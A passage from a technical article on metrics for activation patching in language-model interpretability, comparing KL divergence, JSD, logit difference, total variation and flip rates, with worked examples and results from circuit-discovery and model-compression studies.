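The library then sorts the cases with activations far from normal by how much the output changes. If it hardly changes, the case counts as harmless, because the unusual part of the activation probably lies in directions that the rest of the model ignores. If it changes a lot, the case counts as "pernicious", because the patch may have switched on some unrelated mechanism. The "pernicious" label is a reason to investigate, not proof of a problem, since a patch that correctly restores important information could also have an unusual activation and a large effect. For a single copied component, it makes sense to compute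 the distance at later layers as well as at the patched one, because the copied value came from a real run and may look normal by itself even if its combination with the corrupted run doesn't.

### From many prompts to one number

A patching experiment usually covers many prompts. The researcher should compute a divergence for each prompt and then average the divergences, because averaging the distributions first can hide the effect. Suppose that on one prompt the patch changes the probabilities of two tokens from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), and on another it does the reverse. The KL divergence is 1.76 nats on each prompt, but the average distribution is (0.5, 0.5) both before and after the patch, so the KL divergence between the averages is zero.

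Averaging the distributions over prompts before computing KL never gives a larger value than averaging the per-prompt KLs, because it discards which prompt each token came from, and merging outcomes never raises KL.

Averages of signed measures can hide errors in a similar way. In one of Zhang's experiments, interventions with fixed directions moved the average sentiment score by 94% of the intended amount. But the prompt-by-prompt error exceeded the limit of 40% of the intended change in all eight repetitions, because the score moved too far on some prompts and too little on others.

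Percentages need more care than nats, because a small denominator can dominate the average:

| Prompt | KL(clean \|\| corrupted) | KL(clean \|\| patched) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.752 | 0.240 | 68% |
| 2 | 2.000 | 0.500 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.030 | −200% |

The mean of the three percentages is −19%. Summing each column before dividing gives 1 − 0.770/2.762 = 72%. Both are valid, but the mean depends almost entirely on a prompt where the corruption had hardly any effect. The second figure gives more weight to prompts that the corruption changed a lot, and is usually the better summary.

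Another option is to leave out positions where the two endpoints nearly agree. *What Drives Representation Steering?* does this for directional KL, with three thresholds for the KL between the steered and unsteered outputs. A threshold of 0 left 153,896 positions, 1 left 31,100, and 5 left 2,423. Results were marginally best at 1 and marginally worse at 5, perhaps because too few positions remained. Some pairs may have a denominator of zero. In Zhang's sentiment data, five of the sixteen template pairs had identical source and target texts. Leaving them out didn't change which interventions passed, but including them would have made a normalized KL undefined.

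KL values often vary greatly across prompts, so a researcher should report the mean with the median and a high percentile, or preferably with a plot of all the values. To estimate the uncertainty of the mean, the researcher can draw as many prompts as there were originally, with replacement, recompute the mean, and repeat this a few thousand times. The range containing the middle 95% of these means is an approximate 95% confidence interval. When comparing two components, each resample should use the same prompts for both, because the difference between components often varies less across prompts than either value does. If many prompts come from one template, the researcher should resample whole templates, because near-copies of a prompt add little new evidence.

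Selecting the head with the largest measured effect also biases the estimate of that effect upward. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and part of the top head's lead is likely due to chance. Choosing the head on one half of the prompts and reporting its effect on the other half removes this bias.

### Limits on unrelated prompts

When the aim is to show that an intervention did no damage elsewhere, the mean KL can hide a large change on one prompt. Suppose that 31 unrelated prompts each have a KL of 0.0005 nats and one has 0.015. The mean is 0.00095, just within a limit of 0.001, although one prompt is at fifteen times the limit. If the prompts are resampled with replacement, about 36% of resamples omit the bad prompt and others contain it several times. The 95% interval for the mean therefore runs from 0.0005 to about 0.0019, well above the limit.

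Zhang applies both rules to a panel of 32 multiple-choice questions, with a limit of 0.001 nats. The first rule requires the mean KL over the panel to stay within the limit. The second requires the KL on every prompt to stay within it, so it is always at least as strict. Only one combination of method and behavior came close to passing. When one of the methods steered the model's tendency to refuse requests, the mean KL over eight repetitions was 0.00108 nats. Four of the eight repetitions passed the first rule, and two of those also passed the second.

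Nothing else passed under either rule. Sentiment interventions had mean KLs between 0.0055 and 0.0116 nats, and interventions on multiple-choice answers had between 0.11 and 0.58. The multiple-choice range isn't directly comparable with the others. For those interventions, the panel contained the kind of question they were meant to change, and Zhang computed each question's patch from a version of that question with two answer options swapped. For refusal and sentiment, the patch was a fixed direction from other prompts.

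Zhang's KL values don't all use the same reference or order, and the paper states both for each set of prompts. On the panel of 32 questions, the measure is KL(unpatched || patched). In the task with the two names, Zhang also checks positions other than the answer, using KL(patched || clean) minus KL(corrupted || clean). For the same patch in the running example, the first formula gives 0.645 nats, the second gives 0.349 − 0.554 = −0.205, and Zhang and Nanda's effect is +0.512. The first value can't be negative and shows only that the output changed. The second is negative and the third is positive because the patch brought the output closer to the clean run.

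## Effects that single-action metrics miss

A single-action metric uses only one token or one pair of tokens from the output, so the patch in the running example can have a normalized logit difference of 100% and a KL recovery of only 68%. Such a metric can miss a real effect in at least four ways. The table shows an example of each. All changes are measured from the output before the change, and both divergences are in nats.

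| What happens | Top choice | Probability of Paris | Paris–Rome logit difference | Forward KL | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model prefers Paris less strongly | same | −0.10 | −1.21 | 0.051 | 0.014 |
| A third answer gains | same | −0.20 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.068 |
| Paris and Rome rise together | changes | +0.50 | 0 | 1.550 | 0.318 |
| A circuit beats the full model | same | +0.30 | +2.71 | 0.485 | 0.081 |

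### A weaker preference for the same answer

Suppose the clean run gives Paris a probability of 0.95 and Rome 0.05, and a patch changes these to 0.85 and 0.15. Rome is now three times as likely, but Paris is still the top choice, so counting changed answers shows no effect. Every other measure in the table shows the change, including the other two single-action metrics.

Missing these effects matters most when several components support the same answer. If three components each contribute 1.21 additively to the logit difference, disabling any one of them leaves Paris as the top choice. Disabling all three lowers the logit difference from 2.94 to −0.69 and the probability of Paris to 0.34. Someone who disables the components one at a time and checks only the top choice would conclude that none of them matters.

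Counting flips over many prompts helps a little, but the flip rate depends on how close the prompts were to flipping as well as on the strength of the patch. A patch that lowers the logit difference by 1.21 on every prompt flips only those where Paris started with between 50% and 77% of the pair's probability. The same component can therefore look important on one set of prompts and irrelevant on another.

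### Probability that goes to a third answer

In the running example, the patch raises London's probability by 0.30 without changing the top choice or the logit difference between Paris and Rome. The probability of Paris does change, and KL, JSD and total variation are all nonzero. The logit difference depends only on the ratio of Paris's probability to Rome's, which the patch left unchanged, so this ratio contributes nothing to the forward KL of 0.240 nats. The shift of probability from Paris and Rome to the other tokens contributes 0.226 nats, and changes in the relative probabilities of those other tokens contribute the remaining 0.014.

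Comparing the right answer with whichever other token has the highest logit, instead of with a token chosen in advance, partly fixes this. In the example, this margin falls from 0.69 to 0.05 because London's logit is now almost as high as Paris's. But this only works if a single token overtakes Rome. If the 0.30 were split equally among ten other cities, Rome would still be the runner-up and the margin would still be 0.69, even though forward KL would be at least 0.309 nats.

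### Both answers rise or fall together

Now suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.60, Paris 0.10, Rome 0.05 and all other tokens 0.25. A patch adds 3.93 to the logits of both Paris and Rome, which raises their probabilities to 0.60 and 0.30. The patch makes the model much more likely to name a city, but it doesn't change how likely Paris is relative to Rome.

The logit difference between Paris and Rome doesn't change, because the patch shifts both logits equally and the subtraction cancels the shift. That is the right result when studying how the model tells Paris from Rome, but it misses an important effect when studying how the model recalls a location at all. The top choice and the probability of Paris do change, but they can mislead in the opposite direction. A gain of 0.50 for Paris looks like evidence that the patch carried the specific answer, even though the patch raised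 Rome's logit by the same amount.

The KL of 1.55 nats is large, but KL alone can't show what kind of change the patch made. The combined probability of the two answers can show this, because it rises from 0.15 to 0.90 while their ratio stays fixed. The combined probability and the logit difference together describe this patch better than any one number.

A raw logit is less reliable than any of these measures and can move in the opposite direction to the token's probability. When Dura and colleagues patched a model on one arithmetic problem, the target token's logit fell from 22.61 to 19.05 while its probability rose from 80.6% to 98.8%.

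### A circuit that beats the full model

A circuit is supposed to explain what the full model does, so it should reproduce the model's uncertainty as well as its answers. Suppose the full model gives the running example's clean output, (0.60, 0.30, 0.08, 0.02), and a proposed circuit gives (0.90, 0.03, 0.05, 0.02). The circuit's normalized logit difference is 203%, so a score that rewards a larger logit difference ranks it above a perfect copy of the model. Its KL recovery is 36%, because KL penalizes any departure from the reference, even an improvement.

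This problem is one reason why automated circuit searches use KL. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced an influential search method called ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery. It begins with every connection in the model and works backward from the output to the input. At each connection, it does the following:

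1. It replaces the connection's activation with the value from a corrupted prompt, keeping all earlier replacements in place.
2. It computes KL(full model || remaining circuit), averaged over the prompts.
3. If KL has risen by less than a fixed threshold, it removes the connection permanently. Otherwise, it restores the connection.

If the researcher replaces KL in the second step with a task metric such as the logit difference, the search keeps any removal that improves the score, including the removal of parts that normally suppress the right answer. Conmy and colleagues call this over-optimization and observed it on indirect-object identification, the earlier task about John and Mary. On their version of the task, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 4.11, which corresponds to odds of about 60 to 1 for the right answer over the wrong one. The circuit that earlier researchers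 found by hand has a logit difference of 3.24. Searches that optimized the task metric could produce circuits with logit differences above 15, or odds of more than 3 million to 1.

Conmy and colleagues found the search unstable when it tried to match the full model's logit difference instead of maximizing the circuit's. In one run of an early version, the circuit's logit difference went as high as 5.0 and as low as 1.5. Whether the search keeps a component depends on whether the circuit is currently above or below the target, so the result depends on the order in which the search visits the connections. A circuit can also match the target exactly while being too confident on half the prompts and too doubtful on the other half, because errors in a signed measure can cancel when averaged.

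The two measures can still agree on most circuits. The next table lists the results for a four-layer model completing the documentation of a Python function.

| Circuit | Connections | KL from full model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| ACDC using KL, low threshold | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| ACDC using logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Eight heads found by hand, all connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
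| Circuit found by hand | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC using KL, high threshold | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |

KL and logit difference rank the five circuits in the same order. The rankings differ only in where they place the full model, which has a lower logit difference than the 258-connection circuit. The table also shows that a search guided by KL can slightly overshoot the full model's logit difference and, if the threshold is too high, can return a circuit that gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one.

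### How much KL improved the searches

Conmy and colleagues also compared circuits from automated searches with circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, across three tasks. The three search methods were ACDC, Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep, and a head-importance score, which ranks parts by their gradients. The numbers below are areas under a curve that plots correct detections against false ones. A perfect search scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5. "Greater-than" is the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

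| Search method | Task | With KL | With task metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| ACDC | Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| ACDC | Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Subnetwork Probing | Python documentation | 0.937 | 0.942 |
| Subnetwork Probing | Greater-than | 0.806 | 0.812 |
| Subnetwork Probing | Indirect object | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Head importance | Python documentation | 0.805 | 0.821 |
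| Head importance | Greater-than | 0.693 | 0.706 |
| Head importance | Indirect object | 0.789 | 0.836 |

The task metric scores higher in five of the nine comparisons, but never by more than 0.05. KL scores higher by more than 0.1 in three, two of them with ACDC. We would expect this if over-optimization is the main problem. ACDC makes thousands of decisions, each building on the last, so a score that rewards the wrong thing leads it further from the model at each step. The head-importance score ranks every part of the unaltered model once, so it cannot over-optimize the metric.

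Conmy and colleagues call KL the "least flawed" metric they tried and recommend using it more widely, but they treat the Python task as an exception. They also decline to name a best method for all tasks, and warn that the circuits found by hand may include unnecessary connections and lack important ones. A low score in the table can therefore partly reflect errors in the reference circuit.

### Negative heads

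Some attention heads lower the probability of the right answer. In the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small has two well-studied heads of this kind, called negative name movers. Removing them raises the logit difference, so a search that maximizes this metric tends to discard them. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC missed both heads at every threshold when it used logit difference. KL helped, but ACDC still found them only at very low thresholds. One such run kept 443 of the model's 32,923 connections and included many heads that the original study of this circuit doesn't mention.

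The failure comes from maximizing the logit difference, not from the metric itself. Zhang and Nanda tested the same heads by patching each of the model's 144 attention heads separately on 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. When they made the corrupted prompts by swapping names, the probability metric detected one of the two negative heads, while logit difference and KL each detected both. All three metrics detected three of the four S-inhibition heads, one of the two induction heads and neither of the two duplicate-token heads.

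Probability can miss a negative head because the model already favors the other name in the corrupted run, so the right name's probability has little room to fall. Suppose that probability is 0.02, and restoring a negative head lowers it to 0.005, with the remaining probability on the other name both times. The probability metric changes by only 0.015, but two other metrics show large effects. The logit difference falls by 1.40, and if the clean run gives the right name a probability of 0.98, forward KL from the clean run rises by 1.36 nats.

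When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts with random noise instead, they found both negative heads using the probability metric. Their result is a reason not to rely on probability alone, but it doesn't favor KL over the logit difference, which they recommend.

### Scoring connections with gradients

In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) compared ways of choosing a circuit's connections on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They patched each of the model's 32,491 connections separately, and also tested two gradient-based estimates, basic attribution patching and a version that averages gradients over five points (integrated gradients). With each method they built circuits of 30 to 1,000 connections, and up to 2,000 if none of the smaller ones worked.

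Hanna and colleagues then tested each circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well it preserves the model's performance on the task when every connection outside the circuit carries its corrupted activation. A score of 0 matches the corrupted run's performance, and 1 matches the full model's. In the indirect-object task, circuits chosen by real patching quickly passed 0.8, while the gradient-based circuits leveled off at 0.6. They note that this gap appeared only with logit difference, not with KL.

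KL was used only to score connections. The final test always used the task's own metric, here the logit difference, so the result doesn't show that the circuits looked faithful under one measure and unfaithful under the other. It suggests that KL can be a better guide to choosing connections even when only the logit difference matters to the researcher. Likewise, when Hanna and colleagues picked the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85 for each task, every one came from real patching or from averaged gradients of KL.

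In another of their tasks, the model had to complete phrases such as "diamonds, and other" with the right category, such as "gems". Averaged gradients of KL produced a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 connections, but neither version of real patching did. Hanna and colleagues suspect that this circuit may perform so well because it lacks important heads that lower performance. If so, choosing connections by KL doesn't reliably prevent the over-optimization that KL is supposed to prevent. KL penalizes a circuit for outperforming the model only if it is computed for the finished circuit, whereas this method uses KL to estimate the importance of separate connections.

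### JSD and margin in chain-of-thought patching

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Dura and colleagues used 32 arithmetic word problems to look for the attention heads that carry its effect in Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with about half a billion parameters. In the clean run, the prompt includes a worked example with reasoning, and the model reasons before it writes "The answer is". In the corrupted run, the example gives only an answer, and the model answers directly.

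The clean run contains many reasoning tokens, but the corrupted run has only one position of interest, the one just after "The answer is". The researchers therefore copied each head's output at each reasoning token, one at a time, into that position. They measured the JSD between the patched and clean outputs, as well as margin recovery. The margin is the target token's lead over its strongest competitor, and margin recovery is the share of the gap between the clean and corrupted margins that the patch restored.

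Patching one head at a time achieved little. The next experiment grouped the reasoning tokens by part of speech, took the three best heads for each group, and patched all of these heads together. The best heads were those that gave the lowest JSD in one run and those that gave the highest margin recovery in another. One control used activations from the reasoning about a different problem, and a second used random activations.

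Before patching, the average JSD was 0.3865 nats. Patching in activations from the same problem lowered it to 0.2415, and activations from a different problem lowered it to 0.2594. Margin recovery with the same problem's activations averaged 0.178. Random activations didn't reproduce the improvement on either metric, even though the researchers selected the best-scoring heads for them too. This is good evidence that the improvement didn't come just from choosing the best of many patches.

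JSD fell by 38%, about twice the margin recovery of 18%. Much of that difference arises because JSD is a squared distance, and the square root of the average JSD fell by only 21%. The 38% and 18% figures also come from different sets of heads.

The control with a different problem kept 88% of the drop in JSD, although that problem's reasoning contains neither the right numbers nor the right answer. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the patch restored the model's reasoning about the original problem. Dura and colleagues conclude that the heads carry partly reusable support for reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the patch changed how confident the model was in its answer, or which kinds of number it considered, and that this reduced the JSD from the clean output.

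On individual problems, the two metrics could lead to opposite results. In one subtraction problem, the heads selected using JSD lowered the target token's probability from 23.9% to 2.5%, while those selected using margin raised it to 56.4%. In an addition problem, the heads selected using margin raised the target's probability from 28.2% to 52.3%, but margin recovery was −0.03. This can happen if a competing token gained even more, or if the clean run's margin was lower than the corrupted run's. The second possibility is a concern because the model got 11 of the 32 problems wrong even with reasoning, and on those problems moving toward the clean run may not move the model toward the right answer.

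### Disabling the selected heads

The researchers also set the selected heads' outputs to zero and counted how many problems the model still solved. They tested the model with reasoning, with direct answers, and with the bare equation, such as "14 + 312 =". The table shows their percentages as correct answers out of 32.

| Heads set to zero | Selected by | With reasoning | Direct answer | Bare equation |
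|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| From same-problem patching | JSD | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| From same-problem patching | Margin | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| From different-problem patching | JSD | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| From different-problem patching | Margin | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| From random activations | JSD | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| From random activations | Margin | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Chosen at random | | 12 | 5 | 11 |

The table gives no real evidence that the heads selected by JSD are more important than those selected by margin. The counts are 0 for JSD and 2 for margin, a difference that comes from only two problems. If the two sets of heads were equally important, both problems would still favor the same set half the time.

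Heads selected with random activations are the more informative control. Disabling them left the model with 4 correct answers in the JSD version, and a difference as lopsided as 0 against 4 would arise by chance one time in eight. With direct answers and bare equations, these heads did about as much damage as the others. Dura and colleagues point out that this procedure picks heads that react strongly to any disturbance, so it isn't a neutral baseline. That is fair, but the same concern applies to the main experiment, where such heads are also more likely to score well. The comparison with heads chosen at random gives much stronger evidence. A result of 0 against 12 would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times, so the selected heads do matter for something, though it is less clear whether they matter specifically for reasoning.

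The two metrics selected similar heads. In the same-problem experiment, an average of 56% of the heads selected by either metric for a problem were selected by both. With random activations, the overlap was 7.5%. The researchers tested one small model and always selected three heads per part of speech, so the overlap might be different in a larger model or if they selected more or fewer heads.

### How often the metric changes the conclusion

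Patching studies from 2026 use both kinds of measure. Khadka searches with KL but mostly tests the results with logit difference. *What Drives Representation Steering?* relies on logit difference, and Yan and colleagues use JSD for a task with no single right answer.

In the comparisons above, the choice of metric changed the conclusion in a minority of cases. The difference exceeded 0.1 in three of the nine searches by Conmy and colleagues. In Zhang and Nanda's study, switching from probability to logit difference detected one more of the 13 heads in the five classes they examined. Hanna and colleagues attribute a gap to the logit difference in one of their six tasks. These counts aren't comparable enough to combine into a rate, but they suggest that KL and a well-chosen logit difference usually lead to similar circuits. The metric matters more when a search makes many decisions in sequence,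 when some components work against the right answer, or when the only measure is top choice or probability.

These studies probably understate how often single-action metrics miss an effect. Most of them use tasks with a known answer or set of answers, because such tasks are easier to interpret. In a task chosen for having two obvious answers, probability should shift to an unexpected third one less often. Most of the results also come from GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. For open-ended prompts, where nobody can list the important tokens in advance, there is too little evidence to estimate how often the logit difference would miss a real effect.

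## What a divergence of a given size means for decisions

If a patch changes a model's output by 0.05 nats of forward KL, the patched run gives tokens drawn from the reference run about 5% less probability on average (as a geometric mean). It would take about 60 samples of the reference run's next token to reach odds of 20 to 1 that they didn't come from the patched run. Both interpretations are exact, but most readers want to know how much probability moved and how often the model now prefers a different token.

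### The most that can have moved

Pinsker's inequality gives an upper limit on total variation (TV):

TV ≤ √(KL / 2).

By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.05 nats limits total variation to 0.158, so at most 15.8% of the probability moved. In the running example, forward KL between the clean and patched runs is 0.240 nats, which limits total variation to 0.346. The actual value is 0.30. Because total variation is symmetric, the inequality holds for both directions of KL, and the smaller KL gives the tighter limit.

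*KL Before and After Mixing* (2026) proves the inequality by sorting tokens into two groups, those that gained probability and all the others. Merging the tokens within each group leaves total variation unchanged and can't raise KL, so it is enough to prove the inequality for the two groups. If the first group has probability a in the reference run and b in the patched run, total variation is |a − b|. With b fixed, KL and its first derivative in a are both zero at a = b, and its second derivative is 1/(a(1 − a)), which is at least 4. KL is therefore at least 2(a − b)², and rearranging gives the inequality. In the running example only London gained probability, rising from 0.08 to 0.38, so KL must be at least 2 × 0.30² = 0.18 nats.

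*Pinsker's inequality for adapted total variation* (2025) compares a fair coin with a slightly biased one to show that no smaller constant would work. For a coin that lands heads 55% of the time, KL from the fair coin is 0.00501 nats, and the limit on total variation and the actual total variation are both 0.0500.

Above 2 nats, Pinsker's upper bound on total variation distance (TV) exceeds 1 and is useless. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, TV ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL)), as an alternative for large divergences. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), this bound is tighter than Pinsker's above about 1.594 nats.

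A small KL guarantees that a patch moved little probability, but KL can also be large when little probability moved, because total variation places no general upper limit on it, as *On Reverse Pinsker Inequalities* (2015) explains. For example, if a patch lowers one token from 5% to one in a billion and distributes the freed probability proportionally among the other tokens, total variation is only 0.05 but forward KL is 0.84 nats.

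(The name is a historical accident. According to *A historical perspective on Schützenberger-Pinsker inequalities*, the French doctor and mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved the inequality with its best constant in 1953, years before Pinsker's book, which had a worse one.)

Felicio proves that the top choice can change only if total variation is at least half of the leading token's lead in probability. For another token to overtake the leader, the leader's loss and the other token's gain must add up to at least the lead, and neither can be larger than the total variation. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.05 nats at one position can therefore change the top choice only if the lead was below about 32 percentage points.

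In the example's clean run, Paris leads Rome by 30 percentage points. The smallest change that removes this lead gives each token a probability of 0.45 and produces a KL divergence of 0.051 nats, so a divergence of 0.05 nats is slightly too small to remove it. If the two leading tokens had probabilities of 50% and 49%, about 0.00005 nats would be enough.

### How often the top choice changes

These limits describe the worst case. To find what typically happens, Felicio measured 802 compressed or perturbed copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The copies were made with nine families of methods, including quantization (storing weights with fewer bits), pruning, removing whole layers, and adding random noise to the weights. Felicio used teacher forcing to compare each copy with its original at every position in five text collections, which included grade-school math problems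 from GSM8K, multiple-choice questions and Wikipedia text, and recorded forward KL, total variation and the flip rate.

The flip rate was close to total variation. Their ratio had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies, so no fitted constant was needed to estimate one from the other. An average total variation of 0.04 meant that roughly 4% of top choices changed.

For KL, the flip rate was roughly proportional to the square root:

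flip rate ≈ κ √KL.

The coefficient κ ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 across the 54 combinations of model and text that Felicio tested. At 0.05 nats, √KL is 0.224, so between 2.9% and 12.6% of top choices would change, depending on the model and text. Within a single model, κ varied by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6 across texts.

The flip rate varies roughly with the square root of KL, so a reduction in KL brings a proportionally smaller reduction in the flip rate. Felicio compared models trained to tolerate 4-bit weights with ordinary models converted to 4 bits after training. The models trained for 4-bit weights had 0.29 to 0.57 times the KL of the converted models, but 0.55 to 0.77 times the flip rate.

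### Where the square root comes from

If a small perturbation changes the logits in proportion to ε, the gap between the top two logits also changes in proportion to ε. For small changes, KL is half the variance of the logit shift, so it grows with ε². Anything proportional to ε, including the change in the gap, is therefore proportional to √KL.

The flip rate is proportional to ε if the gaps are spread evenly near zero. Suppose 10% of positions have a gap below 1 nat, evenly spread, and a perturbation moves each gap by 0.2 nats, up or down with equal chance. About 2% of positions have a gap below 0.2 nats, and half of those gaps close, so 1% of top choices flip. Halving the perturbation reduces the flip rate to 0.5% and KL to a quarter of its previous value.

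Felicio checked the assumption that a shift is equally likely to favor or disfavor the model's top choice. At positions where the top choices were close, a median of 50.4% of shifts went against the top one. The square-root relation held well up to about 0.25 nats. Above 1 nat it underestimated flips by about a fifth, and it failed for models with 2-bit weights, where 94% to 100% of top choices changed.

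The same reasoning explains why the ratio of flips to total variation is near 1. If only two tokens compete, a small shift in the gap changes each token's probability by a quarter of the shift when they are tied, and by less when one is far ahead. If the gaps are evenly spread, the total probability moved equals the number of flips, so the ratio is exactly 1. In real models, small gaps are more common than an even spread implies, which raises the ratio, but tokens outside the top two also gain or lose probability, which lowers it. These two effects mostly cancelled in Felicio's data.

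### Why averaging makes KL hard to compare

Reports usually average KL over positions, and a reader who takes the square root does so afterwards. The order matters. Here are two patches measured at two positions, each with two equally likely tokens before the patch:

| Patch | KL at position 1 | KL at position 2 | Average KL | Average of √KL | Average total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.224 | 0.154 |
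| Concentrated | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.158 | 0.106 |

A patch with a KL of 0.1 nats at one position and zero at another has the same average KL as a patch with 0.05 nats at both, but it moves about 30% less probability. The expected effect on decisions grows roughly with the square root of KL, so doubling the KL at one position raises the effect there by a factor of only about 1.4, which doesn't make up for having no effect at the other. If one position in seven carried all of the divergence, the average of √KL would be only 38% of the square root of the average KL.

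Felicio found a similar figure on GSM8K, 0.38, compared with 0.75 on natural text. On GSM8K, the models are nearly certain of most tokens, and the divergence comes from a few. This concentration explained 70% of the variation in the conversion from KL to flips, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The remedy is to take the square root at each position and then average, including for Jensen-Shannon distance. Felicio found that the square root of an average JSD converted to flips almost as inconsistently as √KL, with a 3.6-fold range across models and texts, compared with 4.0-fold for √KL. Hellinger distance, averaged position by position, had a 1.54-fold range, and total variation had a 1.33-fold range. Felicio didn't report Jensen-Shannon distance averaged position by position, but it is always between 83% and 100% of Hellinger distance, so it should behave similarly.

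To see how much this matters in practice, Felicio took pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with more flips had the lower divergence:

| Pairs compared | Misordered by KL | Misordered by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different text | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

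A ranking by average KL is therefore reliable when everything else is fixed, such as when a researcher compares components on one set of prompts. Comparing 0.05 nats in one paper with 0.08 in another is much riskier.

Felicio also tested total variation on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. When the larger model always takes its top choice, it accepts a drafted token only if both models have the same top choice. In a real serving system, total variation predicted the acceptance rate with average errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. Predictions from KL, converted with a κ from earlier text, had errors of 2.5% to 5.1% on math problems and 18% to 22% on code.

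### Predictions that failed

A good fit to existing data is weak evidence, so Felicio registered five predictions before generating a new collection of text, which consisted of Python solutions to programming tasks. All eight models came from the main study.

| Prediction for the Python text | Held for |
|---|---|
| Flips grow as KL to a power between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 models |
| The ratio of flips to total variation is between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
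| The ratio of average total variation to the average of √KL is between 0.44 and 0.51 | 4 of 8 |
| κ is within 15% of a value predicted from how concentrated the divergence is | 3 of 8 |
| Every family of methods is within 5.5% of one shared KL curve | 0 of 8 |

All three failures concern KL. The last prediction was stricter than the claim it was meant to test, since only 38% of the original combinations of model and text would have passed it. But the shared curve also fit worse on Python, where a family's typical deviation from it was 7.5%, up from 2.4% on the original texts, and the maximum was 43%. Measured against total variation, the typical deviation on Python was 2.7%. The success of total variation is weaker evidence than it seems because the registered range was wide, although the observed ratios were all between 0.98 and 1.05.

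In a second registered test, on three new models, total variation also missed some of the registered thresholds. On code, flips were 0.91 times total variation for one model and 0.987 for another, below the registered minimum of 0.99. When Felicio used one text to predict flips on another for the same model, total variation had median errors of 9.5% to 15.6%, with one of the three models above the registered limit of 10%. The errors for KL were 34% to 53%.

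### Activation patches may break the pattern

Felicio did not test activation patches. The ratio is near one when perturbations shift logits much as random noise would, and Felicio expects it to depart from one when they don't. Of the perturbation types tested, layer removal is the most like patching because it removes specific computations. It was also the only type that clearly departed from the shared KL curve in the main study, with about 5.5% fewer flips than expected.

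A patch from a chosen prompt is more directed than any of the nine families. For example, copying an activation from the Eiffel Tower run is meant to push the output toward Paris. The calculation above would give twice as many flips if a patch always moved the gap against the current leader, because no shifts would go the other way, and it would give none if a patch always moved the gap in the leader's favor.

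Patching prompts also tend to come from templates, so their gaps may be similar instead of evenly spread. Suppose a patch has the same effect on 100 prompts as in the running example. Total variation is 0.30 on each prompt, but the flip rate is zero because Paris still leads London by 0.40 to 0.38. If a slightly stronger patch raises London to 0.42 and scales down Paris and Rome, total variation is 0.34 and the flip rate is 100%. The ratio of flip rate to total variation rises from 0 to 2.9, even though the patch hardly changed.

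Someone who runs a patching experiment has both output distributions, so they can count flips directly with almost no extra work instead of estimating them from the divergence. The estimate is useful for divergences that someone else reported, but for patches it should be treated as a guess until someone tests it.

### Divergence at temperature zero

Some systems always generate the most likely token, which is the limit of sampling as the temperature goes to zero. Dividing both runs' logits by a temperature T never changes their top choices, but it changes every divergence:

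| Temperature | JSD, clean and patched | JSD, clean and corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.149 |
| 0.5 | 0.146 | 0.369 |
| 0.1 | 0.151 | 0.689 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.693 |
| Limit at 0 | 0 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 |

In the limit, each run gives all its probability to one token, unless there is an exact tie. JSD is then 0 if both runs choose the same token and ln 2 if they don't, so the average JSD over many positions is the flip rate multiplied by ln 2. Total variation becomes 0 or 1, and KL becomes 0 or infinite.

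As the temperature falls to 0, the JSD between the clean and patched runs first rises, then drops to 0 because both rank Paris first. It rises because the clean run soon puts nearly all its probability on Paris, while London and Paris stay nearly tied in the patched run until the temperature is very low. JSD at temperature 1 therefore reflects near-misses that JSD at temperature 0 does not. If a model will only ever produce its top choice, the flip rate measures more directly what users would see at that position.

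### Changes that don't matter to the task

Heimersheim and Nanda object that KL tracks "lots of variation we may not care about". They recommend computing several metrics, since this takes little compute compared with running the model. When the metrics disagree, they trust logit difference most. They consider KL a good metric for comparing full outputs rather than studying one task.

For example, suppose the unpatched run gives "the" a probability of 0.60, "central" 0.10, "Paris" 0.20 and "Rome" 0.10, and a patch swaps the first two probabilities. Both continuations are fine, and the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome" haven't changed. But forward KL is 0.896 nats, more than the 0.752 between the clean and corrupted runs in our earlier example. A search for components that recall locations could therefore rank this patch above one that changes the city.

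Logit difference avoids this problem, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it can give a high score to a patch that damages the model. The broken patch described earlier, for example, scored +74%.

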